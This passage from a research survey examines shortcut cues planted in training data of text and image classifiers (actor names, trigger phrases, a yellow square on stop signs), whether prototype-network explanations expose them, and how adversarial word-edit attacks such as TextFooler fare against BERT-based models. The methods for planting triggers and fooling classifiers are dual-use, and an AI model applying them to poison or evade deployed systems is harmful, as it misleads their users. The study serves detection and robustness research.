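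Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran the text experiment closest to a prototype display, combining word scores with a search for influential training examples. Bastings and colleagues report that this method found single-token cues in film sentences only 12–13% of the time, which they attribute to the averaged gradients used to score words. It is therefore unclear how much the training examples would have helped with a better word score.

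### Weaker cues and subtler ones

A made-up token that always determines the label is an extreme case. Real shortcuts are ordinary words, often rare ones, that sometimes predict the wrong label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more realistic cue, actors' names. They cut IMDb reviews to two sentences around an actor's name, paired one actor with favourable reviews and another with unfavourable ones, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the shortened reviews. Only 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, about 0.3%, contained a planted name.

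Each test review was run with its original actor, with the "good" actor and with the "bad" one. The bad actor's name cut accuracy on favourable reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%, and the good actor's name cut accuracy on unfavourable reviews from 69.9% to 33.4%. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that carried the opposing actor. Even when each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and agreed with the label in only 80% of those, accuracy on the conflicting reviews fell by 4 points.

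A cue can be common enough to control predictions but too rare to appear among the prototypes. If a network's 20 prototypes were randomly drawn training texts, the chance that at least one contained a planted name would be about 6%, because 1 − (1 − 72/24,862)²⁰ ≈ 0.06. Training does not choose prototypes at random, but the clustering term is an average over all texts, so a prototype that represents only the 72 texts with a planted name barely improves it.

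Eshuijs and colleagues also compared explanation methods by testing whether the planted name scores higher than a control, a random name of the same length in the same review. LIME and their own method, which traces the prediction back through the model's attention, separated planted names from harmless ones better than integrated gradients did. Their method left the widest gap, which helps a user who must choose a cut-off without knowing which names are cues. It finds the few attention heads (components that move information between words) that push the model towards a label as soon as they process the name. Switching these heads off reduced the average loss of accuracy on conflicting reviews from 30 points to 6, which supports the claim that they carry the cue.

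Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, looked for planted phrases across the whole model instead of in one prediction at a time. The method collects word sequences that occur often in the training data and go with one predicted label. It then pastes each sequence into neutral texts and keeps the sequences that still produce the label. To test it, they put phrases such as "this review is crawled" at the start of 20% or 80% of the training texts, with 60% or 90% of the marked texts sharing a label. At 80% and 90%, the method recovered the planted phrases on three of four datasets and missed some on the fourth, which contains short sentences about films. A phrase's agreement with the label helped detection more than its frequency did.

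Zhang and colleagues have weaker evidence that the model had learned the phrases. The summary of their work gives an 18.8% fall in performance, but the detailed results describe a minimal effect on test accuracy. The test texts contained no planted phrases, so accuracy on them could not show whether the model relied on the phrases. Zhang and colleagues instead cite the explanation method's own output as a sign that the model had learned them. This is circular, because if the method had found nothing, there would be no way to tell whether it had failed or the model had ignored the phrases. Bastings and colleagues avoid the problem by checking reliance before they run any explanation method.

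A cue doesn't have to be a word at all. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, sort shortcuts into occurrence, style and concept, and plant seven types:

- Occurrence cues are a single term ("honestly"), any of 15 synonyms of it, or a category, such as a sentence that names a country in some reviews and a city in others.
- Style cues are formal against casual wording, or text in the manner of Shakespeare against text in the manner of Hemingway. Llama2-70b, a large language model, rewrote the reviews.
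- Concept cues occur in beer reviews in which the task is to rate the palate. Remarks on the aroma accompany high ratings and remarks on the appearance accompany low ones, or the praise for the aroma rises and falls with the praise for the palate.

The strength of the cue also varies. In the Yelp restaurant reviews at full strength, the share containing "honestly" rises by 25 percentage points per star, from none of the one-star reviews to all of the five-star reviews. The weaker training sets multiply these probabilities by 0.8 or 0.6. Zhou and colleagues then test each model on a normal set with the same pattern and on one that reverses it. They measure macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes. This table shows how many points macro F1 fell from the normal set to the reversed one for full-strength cues.

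| Planted cue (dataset) | BERT | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Llama3-8b | A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| single term (Yelp) | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| synonyms (Yelp) | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| country or city (Yelp) | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| formal or casual (Yelp) | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 |
| author's style (Yelp) | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 36.2 |
| aroma or appearance (beer) | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 18.8 |
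| aroma follows palate (beer) | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 | 16.5 |

BERT lost more than 10 points on every cue. The Llama models usually lost less, but a larger model did not always lose less than a smaller one. Llama3-8b hardly reacted to synonyms but lost about 25 points when formality was the cue. Llama2-13b dropped 56 points, though Zhou and colleagues don't mark this drop as statistically significant, so it may come from erratic runs. A2R, a method built to resist shortcuts, selects the sentences that justify a label and ignores the rest. The country or city cue, which sits in its own sentence, barely affected A2R, but A2R did worse than BERT on Yelp when the cue was spread through the style of the whole text.

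Zhou and colleagues also checked a salience method, SHAP, on 100 Yelp reviews with occurrence cues. In BERT, "honestly" received an average score of 1.58 towards five stars, while other words scored almost zero. When the cue was weaker, its score fell to about a third of that. They did not try SHAP on style cues, where no single word is the cue. Showing whole training texts might work better for style cues than highlighting words, because three reviews in mock-Shakespearean English would be hard to overlook. No experiment in this literature has tested this. Zhou and colleagues also concede that rewriting a middling review in a different style may change its true rating, which would make its label unreliable.

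### A yellow square on the stop signs

The closest evidence on prototype networks comes from images. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *This looks More Like that*, planted a cue in ProtoPNet, the image network that many later prototype designs build on. ProtoPNet compares regions of a photograph with prototypes taken from regions of training photographs. It displays a match as a heatmap, made by stretching a coarse grid of similarities to the size of the picture.

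Gautam and colleagues trained a prototype network on five classes of traffic signs, with ten prototypes per class. They put a yellow square, like a sticky note, on every stop sign in the training set and on no other sign. The trained network recognised 100% of stop signs with the square but 6.5% of those without it, so it relied almost entirely on the square to recognise them.

None of the heatmaps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly showed the square, as some would have if the display were adequate. Prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it, and removing both cut accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, which suggested that these two were responsible for the shortcut. Gautam and colleagues then retrained the final layer to give the remaining eight prototypes new weights. Accuracy on signs with the square rose back to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The other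 eight prototypes had also encoded the square, although their heatmaps did not show it.

Their own method, Prototypical Relevance Propagation, starts from a prototype's similarity score and passes it back through the encoder layer by layer. Each unit receives a share in proportion to its contribution, until the score is spread over the pixels. The stretched heatmap skips the encoder and treats each cell of the coarse grid as if it depended only on the matching part of the picture, but a cell draws on a much wider area. Gautam and colleagues compared the two displays on a second network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs. The stretched heatmaps highlighted broad areas near the square. The relevance maps highlighted the square itself for all ten prototypes, strongly for seven.

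To check which display was more accurate, they started from a random picture and copied in pixels from a real stop sign in the order each method ranked them, most relevant first. Similarity to the prototypes rose much faster when the pixels followed the relevance maps' ranking. This is evidence that the maps show what activates a prototype, but it doesn't show that the square decides the class. The network trained with the square on half the stop signs still recognised 94.6% of clean ones, and the one trained with it on a fifth recognised 95.8%.

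Those high figures don't prove that the network was safe, because removing a cue is a lenient test. A network trained on both marked and unmarked stop signs can learn to recognise either kind, so its accuracy on unmarked signs says little about how it treats the square. In another experiment, they added the square to 15% of the stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed limits. The network then recognised 96.0% of clean stop signs but only 1.0% of those with the square. Only one of the ten speed-limit prototypes appeared to show the square. Removing that prototype raised accuracy on marked stop signs to 6.5%, but retraining the final layer lowered it to 2.5%.

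The cause of this failure, an encoder that spreads a cue over most of the prototypes, can arise with any kind of input. The failure would take a different form in text networks such as ProtoTEx and proto-lm, which display whole training texts and have no stretched heatmap to misplace. But a whole text is an even coarser display than a region of a photograph.

### A test for text prototype networks

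A literature search found no experiment that plants a cue in the training data of a text prototype network and tests whether the displayed prototypes reveal it. The closest is a user study by Das and colleagues, in which prototype explanations helped non-experts recognise propaganda. It did not test whether readers could tell from the explanations that a network was doing a different task. The studies above already contain the parts needed for a planted-cue test.

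1. Build the training sets. Take film reviews with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable labels. Keep one set clean. In the planted sets, start every review with "Seen on a Tuesday" or "Seen on a Thursday". Let Tuesday go with favourable reviews and Thursday with unfavourable ones in 70%, 90% or 100% of cases.
2. Train the same prototype network on every set, several times from different random starts, along with an ordinary classifier on the same encoder. Use the repaired design, with no negative weights, projected prototypes and ranking by contribution, so that a failure can't come from the arithmetic.
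3. Check reliance. Run each held-out review with the agreeing sentence, with no sentence, and with the opposing sentence. Removing the sentence shows whether the network needs it. Swapping it shows whether the sentence can override the prose.
4. Record the display. Select reviews whose label flips when only the day changes, since the day demonstrably decided those. For each one, save the prototype texts, similarities and contributions that a user would see.
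5. Score the display by whether readers can identify the day as the basis of the decision.

The higher the agreement level, the more a classifier gains in training by using the cue. If the day and the prose are independent once the label is known, an ideal classifier adds up their log-odds. "Tuesday" adds ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 towards favourable at 70% agreement and ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 at 90%. Suppose the prose alone makes a review 80% likely to be unfavourable, which adds ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 the other way. The prose then outweighs the day at 70% agreement but not at 90%. At 100% the day's log-odds are infinite and the prose becomes irrelevant. Training should therefore produce some reliance on the day at every level. If the swap flips almost no labels at 70%, a display that shows no trace of the day is correct at that level and should not lose marks.

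A second series should vary how often the cue occurs. Eshuijs and colleagues found strong effects from a cue in 0.3% of reviews, and the calculation above suggests that prototypes will rarely show anything so uncommon. A third series could use a writing style as the cue instead of a sentence.

### When a displayed cue counts as exposure

The obvious score, the share of displayed prototype texts that contain the cue, is nearly worthless because a network that ignores the cue can also score highly. At 90% agreement, 90% of the favourable training reviews begin with "Seen on a Tuesday", so favourable prototypes drawn at random would contain the sentence 90% of the time. A network that relies on the cue can exceed this base rate by at most 10 points. At 100% agreement, where the reliance is strongest, the base rate is 100% and no network can exceed it.

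A prototype text that contains the cue therefore exposes a shortcut only if a reader can tell the cue from the other features that the displayed texts share. Three displayed texts that all praise the acting and all start with "Seen on a Tuesday" fail that test, as do "9/10" reviews full of ordinary praise. The display would be far more informative if one of the three were "Seen on a Tuesday. Dull and overlong," which shares only the day with the others. At 90% agreement, the training data contains such reviews, but they are labelled "unfavourable". The repaired proto-lm projects its prototypes only onto texts of their own class, so it could never display such a review in support of "favourable", even though these texts are the most likely to reveal a shortcut.

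Readers need a control of their own, because some will blame the day merely because it keeps appearing. The clean network supplies it. Strip the day sentence from every review before the clean network reads it, and put the sentence back on the screen when the texts are displayed. Readers then see reviews and prototypes that start with a day, exactly as they do for the planted network, but the day can't have influenced anything. Anyone who names it is wrong. The exposure score is

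exposure = share of readers who name the cue for the planted network − share who name it for the clean network

A score of zero means that the display gives no usable information about the cue, however often the cue appears on the screen. The numbers in the following example are invented. The agreement level is 90%, and a separate group of 40 readers sees ten decisions from each network. The readers pick the deciding feature from a list that includes the day, the praise for the acting and the length of the review. Another two groups of 40 see the same decisions with the matching words highlighted.

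| Invented results | Planted network | Clean network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips when the day is swapped, 200 reviews | 130 (65%) | 0 (0%) | 65 points |
| Top prototype text contains the day for its class | 98% | 90% | 8 points |
| Readers name the day, whole texts shown | 18 of 40 (45%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 10 points |
| Readers name the day, matching words highlighted | 32 of 40 (80%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 65 points |

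The whole-text display would score 98% if it were scored by counting cues, but its exposure score, a difference between groups of readers, is 10 points. With 40 readers in each group, the standard error is about 11 points, so the score can't be distinguished from zero. With 400 readers in each group, the standard error would fall to about 3.4 points, and a true difference of 10 points would be detectable. The highlighted display scores 65 points with the same network and prototypes.

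Experiments should ask readers which feature decided the prediction rather than whether that feature is legitimate, since readers may disagree about legitimacy. Zhang and colleagues showed four machine-learning developers word rules from models trained on unaltered data and asked which were wrong reasons. The four agreed completely on one dataset. On short film sentences, where the rules came from an LSTM and included "n't" for negative, they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

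Wei and Zhu's ProtoLens is the obvious candidate for a highlighted display, because an experimenter can check directly whether the span it matches to a prototype includes "Seen on a Tuesday". A span that leaves the sentence out may still be influenced by it. If the encoder lets words affect each other's vectors, as BERT does, the vector for "great actors" may already contain information about the day. Deleting the sentence and recomputing the similarity for the same span would show whether the sentence affected the match.

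The experiment by Gautam and colleagues suggests another measurement, which needs no readers. Removing a suspect prototype, as Proto-Trex allows, helps only if it also removes the shortcut. Once the display has led an experimenter to suspect certain prototypes, the experimenter can remove them, retrain the final layer, and swap the day again in the same 200 reviews. If about 130 labels still flip, the remaining prototypes also carry the cue, whatever their texts look like.

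## Shortcuts already present in real datasets

Real datasets contain shortcuts that nobody planted, so experimenters don't know in advance which features to check. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of "Spielberg", a name that predicts positive reviews because his films tend to get them, although the name itself expresses no opinion. "Seagal", the surname of an actor in martial-arts films, counted more heavily than "failure" in a simple classifier that gives every word a weight.

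The weights of such a classifier show how much it relies on each word, but BERT has no weight per word. "Spielberg" may correlate with favourable labels in the training data while BERT ignores it, because the words around the name usually reveal the opinion. Counting words in the dataset can therefore identify possible shortcuts, but only an experiment on the trained model can show which of them it uses.

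### From a correlation to a tested shortcut

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps. Its main test uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral, depending on whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither.

GPT-4o, a large language model, reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes recurring surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One line, for example, returns true if the hypothesis contains "never", "no", "not" or another word from a fixed list. Another language model checks what each line returns on the original pairs, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. Repairing lines and removing duplicates reduces the 625 proposals to 172.

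Ravuru and Srivastava next look for patterns that occur more often with one label. For example, about 32% of contradictions have a listed negation word in the hypothesis, and the published figures imply that about 14% of other pairs do. The odds are 32 to 68 for contradictions and 14 to 86 for other pairs, an odds ratio of about 2.9. A pattern qualifies if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant on 70% of the pairs, after a correction for the number of tests, and again on the other 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava keep the ten best.

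They then look at pairs where a pattern points to the wrong label, such as neutral pairs with a negation in the hypothesis. A model that relies on the negation should label these pairs as contradictions unusually often. All ten patterns passed this test for both BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained successor of BERT. Something else in those pairs could still explain the errors, so in the last step they edit the pattern out.

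GPT-4o rewrites each pair so that the code returns false while the correct label stays the same. The other language model then labels the new pair without seeing the old label, and GPT-4o tries again if the two labels differ. Ravuru and Srivastava measure how far the model's probability for the suspected label falls from the original pair to the edited one. They count a pattern as exploited if the average fall exceeds 3 points and is significant at the 1% level.

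Their worked example shows a weakness in this step. The original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The pair is still a contradiction, but the code for negation returns false only because its list contains "can't" and not "cannot". A model that responds to negation in general would barely react to this edit, so the test can understate the model's reliance on negation.

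### What the models turned out to use

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Share of that label's pairs | Average fall (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| over half the shorter sentence's words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | 13.2 | yes | yes |
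| shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | 11.4 | yes | yes |
| hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in one sentence only | contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | 8.6 | yes | yes |
| negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| absolute words of opposite sense in the two sentences | contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | 10.1 | yes | no |
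| "there", "is", "are" or "was", then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 6.8 | yes | no |
| "and", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | 6.7 | yes | no |
| "always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | no | no |

The odds ratio is a poor guide to which patterns a model uses. The pattern with the strongest correlation in the data was the only one that failed for both models, and the largest fall came from a pattern found in most pairs of every kind.

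"Not shown" would be a fairer verdict for the last row than failure. Its fall of 7.4 points is larger than two of the confirmed ones, but it was measured on 27 edited pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, yet they take the result to mean that the model does not use the shortcut.

When several patterns occur in one pair, GPT-4o removes them together, and the whole fall is attributed to each one. The edit to the temple example removed four at once. Ravuru and Srivastava accept that the figure for each confirmed pattern is therefore an upper bound on its individual effect.

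Some edits may also have changed the correct answer. A reviewer checked 50 of the edited MNLI pairs and found that 45 clearly kept their label. If one contradiction in ten became neutral, a perfect classifier's probability of contradiction would fall by up to 10 points on average with no shortcut involved. The true contribution is probably much smaller, because the five doubtful cases were mild, such as "never" softened to "rarely". Comparing BERT with RoBERTa is a better safeguard, because both received the same edited pairs. A change in the correct answer should have moved RoBERTa's probabilities too, but they moved by less than 3 points on three of the contradiction patterns.

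Word overlap, which affected both models, has no such safeguard. Replacing shared words with paraphrases can also make an entailment harder to recognise, so a sound model might lose some confidence. The evidence for this shortcut comes from HANS, a test set of pairs that share most of their words although many are not entailments. In the word-overlap category of HANS, BERT got 9.5% of the non-entailments right, averaged over three runs that varied widely. RoBERTa got 80.5%, so it seems to depend on overlap much less, even though both models count as exploiting it.

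On film reviews, the same procedure found no exploited pattern among the eight it could test on IMDb and the five on SST-2, a set of short film sentences. The probabilities moved by less than one point on average. The patterns were words that express an opinion, such as "excellent", "stupid" and "terrible". The edits removed these words but kept the opinion, which BERT could still recognise without them. This does not rule out shortcuts in sentiment classifiers, because the ten patterns selected for each dataset included no rating, actor's name or writing style. The check also used a single training run of BERT.

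The edits can confirm that a model uses a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether that pattern is a shortcut. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, all ten patterns were confirmed for both models. Six contain words for religious, ethnic or sexual identities, which a model clearly should not treat as toxic. The largest fall, 67 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot", which most people would accept as a reason to call a comment toxic.

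### What similar training texts reveal

Wang and Culotta compared the labels of similar training texts to tell "Spielberg" from words that express an opinion. For each sentence containing a suspect word, they took up to five words on either side and found the most similar context in a sentence without that word. The context "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a favourable review, matches "it's rare to see a movie that", from an unfavourable one. The label changes with the word, so "refreshing" is probably genuine evidence. "Under the direction of spielberg" matches "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences are favourable, so the name probably made no difference to the label.

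Even with the labels, the matched pairs were not enough to tell genuine words from spurious ones, because several of each had similar average effects. This was partly because the data doesn't always contain a good match. Wang and Culotta therefore had people mark a few hundred words as genuine or spurious, and trained a second classifier on these words using both the effects and the closeness of the matches. This classifier ranked a random spurious word above a random genuine one 66% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

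Prototype displays usually don't show the contrast between labels, because they present texts that support the predicted class. Influence functions instead choose training texts by estimating how much each one affected a prediction. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov proposed them in 2020 as a way to reveal artifacts in the data. Friedrich and colleagues cite a comparison in which different methods of this kind selected different examples for the same prediction.

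The prototypes that Friedrich and colleagues publish for Proto-Trex contain a possible shortcut that a reader could spot, the exclamation mark. Their sentence-level network learned ten prototypes from Yelp reviews. Four of the five favourable ones contain exclamation marks, and none of the five unfavourable ones does, although angry customers can use them too. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and anyone who searches ten texts for differences will find some. In a version built on GPT-2, three of the five favourable prototypes and one of the five unfavourable ones contain exclamation marks. The prototypes alone can't establish whether the network relies on the marks. Deleting them from test reviews and measuring the change in score would, but Friedrich and colleagues did not try this.

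Individual decisions are no easier to interpret. For "I really like the good food and kind service here", the largest contribution (0.52 × 8.07 = 4.20) comes from a text that begins "Oliver Rocks!" and mentions neither food nor service. A review that praises both is far more similar to the input but contributes 2.55. The reader has to guess what the input shares with the first text.

Highlighted words may not reveal which shortcuts a network uses. In the same experiments, Friedrich and colleagues let an attention layer choose the words for their word-level version, and it tended to choose punctuation and very common words. They attribute this to how heavily the vectors of such words depend on context. A highlighted full stop may therefore represent the meaning of the whole sentence, and a highlighted exclamation mark would not prove that the network relies on punctuation.

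### Correcting a suspect prototype

Proto-Trex users can act on a suspicion by removing, adding or replacing a prototype, and the system then retrains the final layer. Users who dislike a prototype but have no better text in mind can have the system learn a new one. Users can also suggest a sentence and rate their certainty about it from 0 to 1. At a certainty of 0.5, the network kept a prototype it had found itself, but at 1 it adopted the user's sentence, "They offer a bad service."

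Friedrich and colleagues hoped to avoid Clever Hans behaviour by letting users change a network's prototypes, but they mainly measured whether accuracy survived the changes. On Yelp reviews, accuracy was 93.64% originally, 93.61% after removing one prototype, 93.79% after adding one and 93.78% after replacing one. Five runs of the same network type varied by about 0.16 points, so these differences are too small to be meaningful. Users can evidently change a prototype without harming accuracy. No experiment began with a known shortcut and tested whether the changes removed it.

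The closest measurement used film reviews in which people had marked the words that justify the label. Deleting those words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 22 points in one network and 12 in another, so both networks relied partly on words that people consider relevant. After the interaction changed the prototypes, the drops were 21 and 13 points, so the networks did not rely more on the marked words overall.

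Correcting the prototypes can hide a shortcut. In the earlier one-number example, e = 0.3s + 0.7t, the rating t outweighs the opinion s, and the prototypes lie at 1 and −1. Suppose a user notices that both displayed texts contain a rating and removes it, which sets t = 0 and moves the prototypes to 0.3 and −0.3. An unfavourable review with "9/10" still has e = 0.4, so the network still labels it positive. Its similarity to the positive prototype rises from 0.70 to 0.99, because the distance shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1. The display looks better and no longer contains a rating, but the rating still determines the label.

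### Prototypes of the shortcut itself

Removing a shortcut requires changing the text's vector or how the classifier uses it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with prototypes that represent the shortcut instead of the classes. Its method, PRIFT, starts with a written description of the shortcut, such as "A text written in the style of Shakespeare". The encoder turns the description into a vector v of length 1, which serves as the prototype.

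The inner product of v with a text's vector h gives a number α, which measures how strongly the text shows the style. PRIFT assigns each text to the description it matches best and computes the average of α over each group, written ᾱ. It then replaces h by

h − (α − ᾱ)v

If a text has α = 0.5 in a group that averages 0.3, PRIFT subtracts 0.2v, which moves the text to 0.3 like the rest of its group. The groups' averages can differ, so a classifier may still tell Shakespeare from Hemingway. Gao and colleagues see some separate clusters by style after the correction. They also train the final classifier to give more weight to whichever combination of label and shortcut it handles worst.

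They measure success by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst-served of those combinations, such as harmless comments that mention an identity.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Vector correction only | Reweighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 57.40% | 65.76% | 63.42% | 74.12% |
| MNLI | 67.90% | 73.77% | 71.42% | 79.63% |
| Beer reviews, aroma or appearance as cue | 90.00% | 82.13% | 70.03% | 93.00% |

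On the beer reviews, the method improved results only when its two halves were combined, and each half alone made them worse. The size of the gain on CivilComments is uncertain because the reported figures differ. Gao and colleagues give 74.12% in their main comparison but 78.12% in the text about it, and a later comparison lists 88.12% for PRIFT.

PRIFT's prototypes are readable because people wrote them, and Gao and colleagues therefore call them interpretable, but the method does not use them to explain individual decisions. A display could show α beside the usual prototypes to warn that the input is strongly Shakespearean, but this would show only that the cue is present. The method also needs a description of the shortcut first. GPT-4o was asked to find and describe shortcuts from the training texts, and its descriptions worked almost as well as the handwritten ones on Yelp reviews rewritten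 in the two authors' styles, with worst-group accuracy of 89.98% against 91.15%.

### An answer key for a prototype network

The patterns UNMASK confirmed could establish in advance which explanations are right for real data, as planted cues do for artificial data. The published results for BERT may not hold for a prototype network trained on MNLI with BERT as its encoder, because the prototype layer changes how the model is trained, and even BERT and RoBERTa differ on three patterns. A researcher would therefore have to run the original and edited pairs through the new network and repeat the test. Generating the patterns and edits cost Ravuru and Srivastava less than $10, and they used the same edits for every model.

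Patterns that pass become the correct answers for pairs that contain them and whose prediction changes after the edit. Patterns that fail help identify misleading explanations. For example, if the network ignores "all" in the premise followed by "no" in the hypothesis, the display has misled a reader who attributes the prediction to that contrast. Patterns that fail on only a few dozen edited pairs should stay out of the answer key until larger samples confirm the result.

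Some real shortcuts are too common in the data to be good tests of whether prototypes reveal them. The two sentences in a randomly chosen entailment prototype share more than two words 88.5% of the time, so seeing that overlap in the display is almost no evidence that the network relies on it. Negation is a better test because it occurs in only 31.6% of contradictions. If a network had ten contradiction prototypes drawn at random, eight or more would contain negation only about 0.2% of the time. Seeing that many would be useful evidence of a shortcut, provided that the edits also show the network using negation.

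The key would be incomplete because UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a line of code can test for. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among those it misses. A reader who thinks the writing style of the displayed texts is the shortcut might be right, but would need a separate experiment to prove it.

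## Whether prototype networks resist adversarial word edits

The edits that exposed BERT's reliance on negation each removed a known pattern. An adversarial attack instead tries one small change after another until the classifier gives the wrong label, so it can find weaknesses nobody thought to look for. Sourati and colleagues published the main test of such attacks on text prototype networks in 2024. Their main finding is that prototypes make a language model harder to fool, but this holds against only some attacks, and much of it depends on the settings used in the comparison.

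### Five attacks on three encoders

Sourati and colleagues built prototype networks on three pretrained language models: BART, ELECTRA and a small version of BERT. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary classifier on each model. They used IMDB film reviews, AG News articles on four topics, and DBPedia, which has short Wikipedia summaries in nine categories such as places and species. On unedited texts, the two kinds of classifier always scored within a point of each other.

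Sourati and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In a targeted attack, a program edits a text and uses the class probabilities of the classifier under test to choose the next edit. In a static attack, every network gets the same texts, which were edited in advance to fool other classifiers built on full-size BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Static attacks are much weaker. A targeted attack with TextFooler, a synonym-swapping program, fooled the ordinary BERT classifier on 99.9% of the IMDB reviews it had classified correctly. In the static TextFooler attack, the same classifier got 85.9% of the edited reviews right.

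The table gives success rates for targeted attacks (lower is better), averaged over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset.

| Attack | How it edits a text | Ordinary classifier | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | replaces the most influential words with close synonyms | 84.5% | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| PWWS | swaps in synonyms, starting where a swap does the most damage | 67.5% | 46.8% | 55.7% |
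| DeepWordBug | changes characters in key words | 57.8% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| TextBugger | splits or misspells words, or substitutes similar ones | 53.4% | 31.8% | 41.3% |
| BAE | replaces or inserts words that BERT suggests for the context | 34.8% | 19.3% | 28.4% |

In all 45 comparisons, attacks succeeded less often against the prototype networks at their best settings than against the ordinary classifier. Adding prototypes to BERT lowered TextFooler's success rate from 99.9% to 79.8% on IMDB and from 88.8% to 70.5% on AG News. But BERT with prototypes still misclassified most attacked texts on both datasets. Combined with accuracy on unedited texts, the success rates imply that it got about 19% of the attacked IMDB reviews right, where random guessing would get half. On AG News, it got about 27% right, compared with about 10% for the ordinary classifier.

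Some attacks also had to change more words when the model used prototypes. On IMDB, TextFooler changed an average of 5.0% of the words when it attacked ordinary BERT and 15.4% when it attacked BERT with prototypes. In a review of average length (234 words), that is about 12 words and 36 words. But prototypes did not always help. Attacks on the prototype networks needed more changes in 71.0% of the comparisons at the best settings, but in only 31.0% when Sourati and colleagues averaged over all settings.

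A review with 36 changed words may no longer mean the same thing. To check, Sourati and colleagues compared embeddings of the original and edited texts and found an average similarity of 0.97. This is weak evidence for long texts, because one changed word can reverse a review's opinion while barely changing its embedding. One of their published TextFooler edits turns a Welsh "saint" into a "street", which changes what the sentence is about. Some attacks counted as successes may therefore have changed the correct answer too. This problem affects the comparison between networks less than the absolute rates, although a targeted attack produces different edits for each network.

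Ordinary rewording did little harm to either kind of classifier. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the texts, no network lost more than 1.7 points of accuracy. The damage came from edits that a program selected because they harmed the classifier's predictions.

### What the best settings conceal

Sourati and colleagues trained prototype networks with many combinations of settings, such as the number of prototypes and the weights of the loss terms, and used the most robust settings for their main results. The ordinary classifier had no such settings to choose from. Reporting the best of many results overstates robustness, because the best result is partly luck. If 20 settings are equally robust and their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will look about 3.7 points better than a typical one.

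This matters most for static attacks, where the gains were already small. The table shows accuracy on the edited texts, averaged over the three encoders and, where several attacks were used, over all five.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average of all settings | Ordinary classifier trained on edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 69.7% | 76.1% | 68.4% | 73.0% |
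| DBPedia | 71.9% | 75.5% | 69.6% | 84.9% |
| IMDB | 85.5% | 87.2% | 78.7% | 90.2% |
| AdvGLUE | 38.7% | 55.7% | 47.0% | not tested |

Sourati and colleagues report that prototype networks won in 93.7% of the static conditions. They describe this as a share of "all variations of experimental setups and hyperparameters", but it matches the results at the best settings, where prototypes won 45 of 48 comparisons. Averaged over all settings, prototypes won only 31.2%, which is 14 wins and a tie by the published figures. The average prototype network lost all 15 comparisons on IMDB and 12 of 15 on DBPedia.

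The average is too harsh a test because it includes settings that no careful developer would use. A fair procedure would choose the settings on one set of attacked texts and report results on another. Until somebody does this, the best and average results are reasonable bounds. Overall, targeted attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time against ordinary classifiers, 37.8% against prototype networks at their best and 47.6% against the average prototype network, so a bit more than half of the improvement remains after averaging. For static attacks on the three large datasets, no improvement remains after averaging.

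The exception is AdvGLUE, a benchmark of texts edited to mislead language models. Sourati and colleagues used 148 of its short sentences about films, taken originally from SST-2. At their best settings, prototypes raised accuracy from 29.8% to 50.4% with BART, from 42.0% to 51.1% with BERT and from 44.3% to 65.6% with ELECTRA. Accuracy also rose on average for all three encoders.

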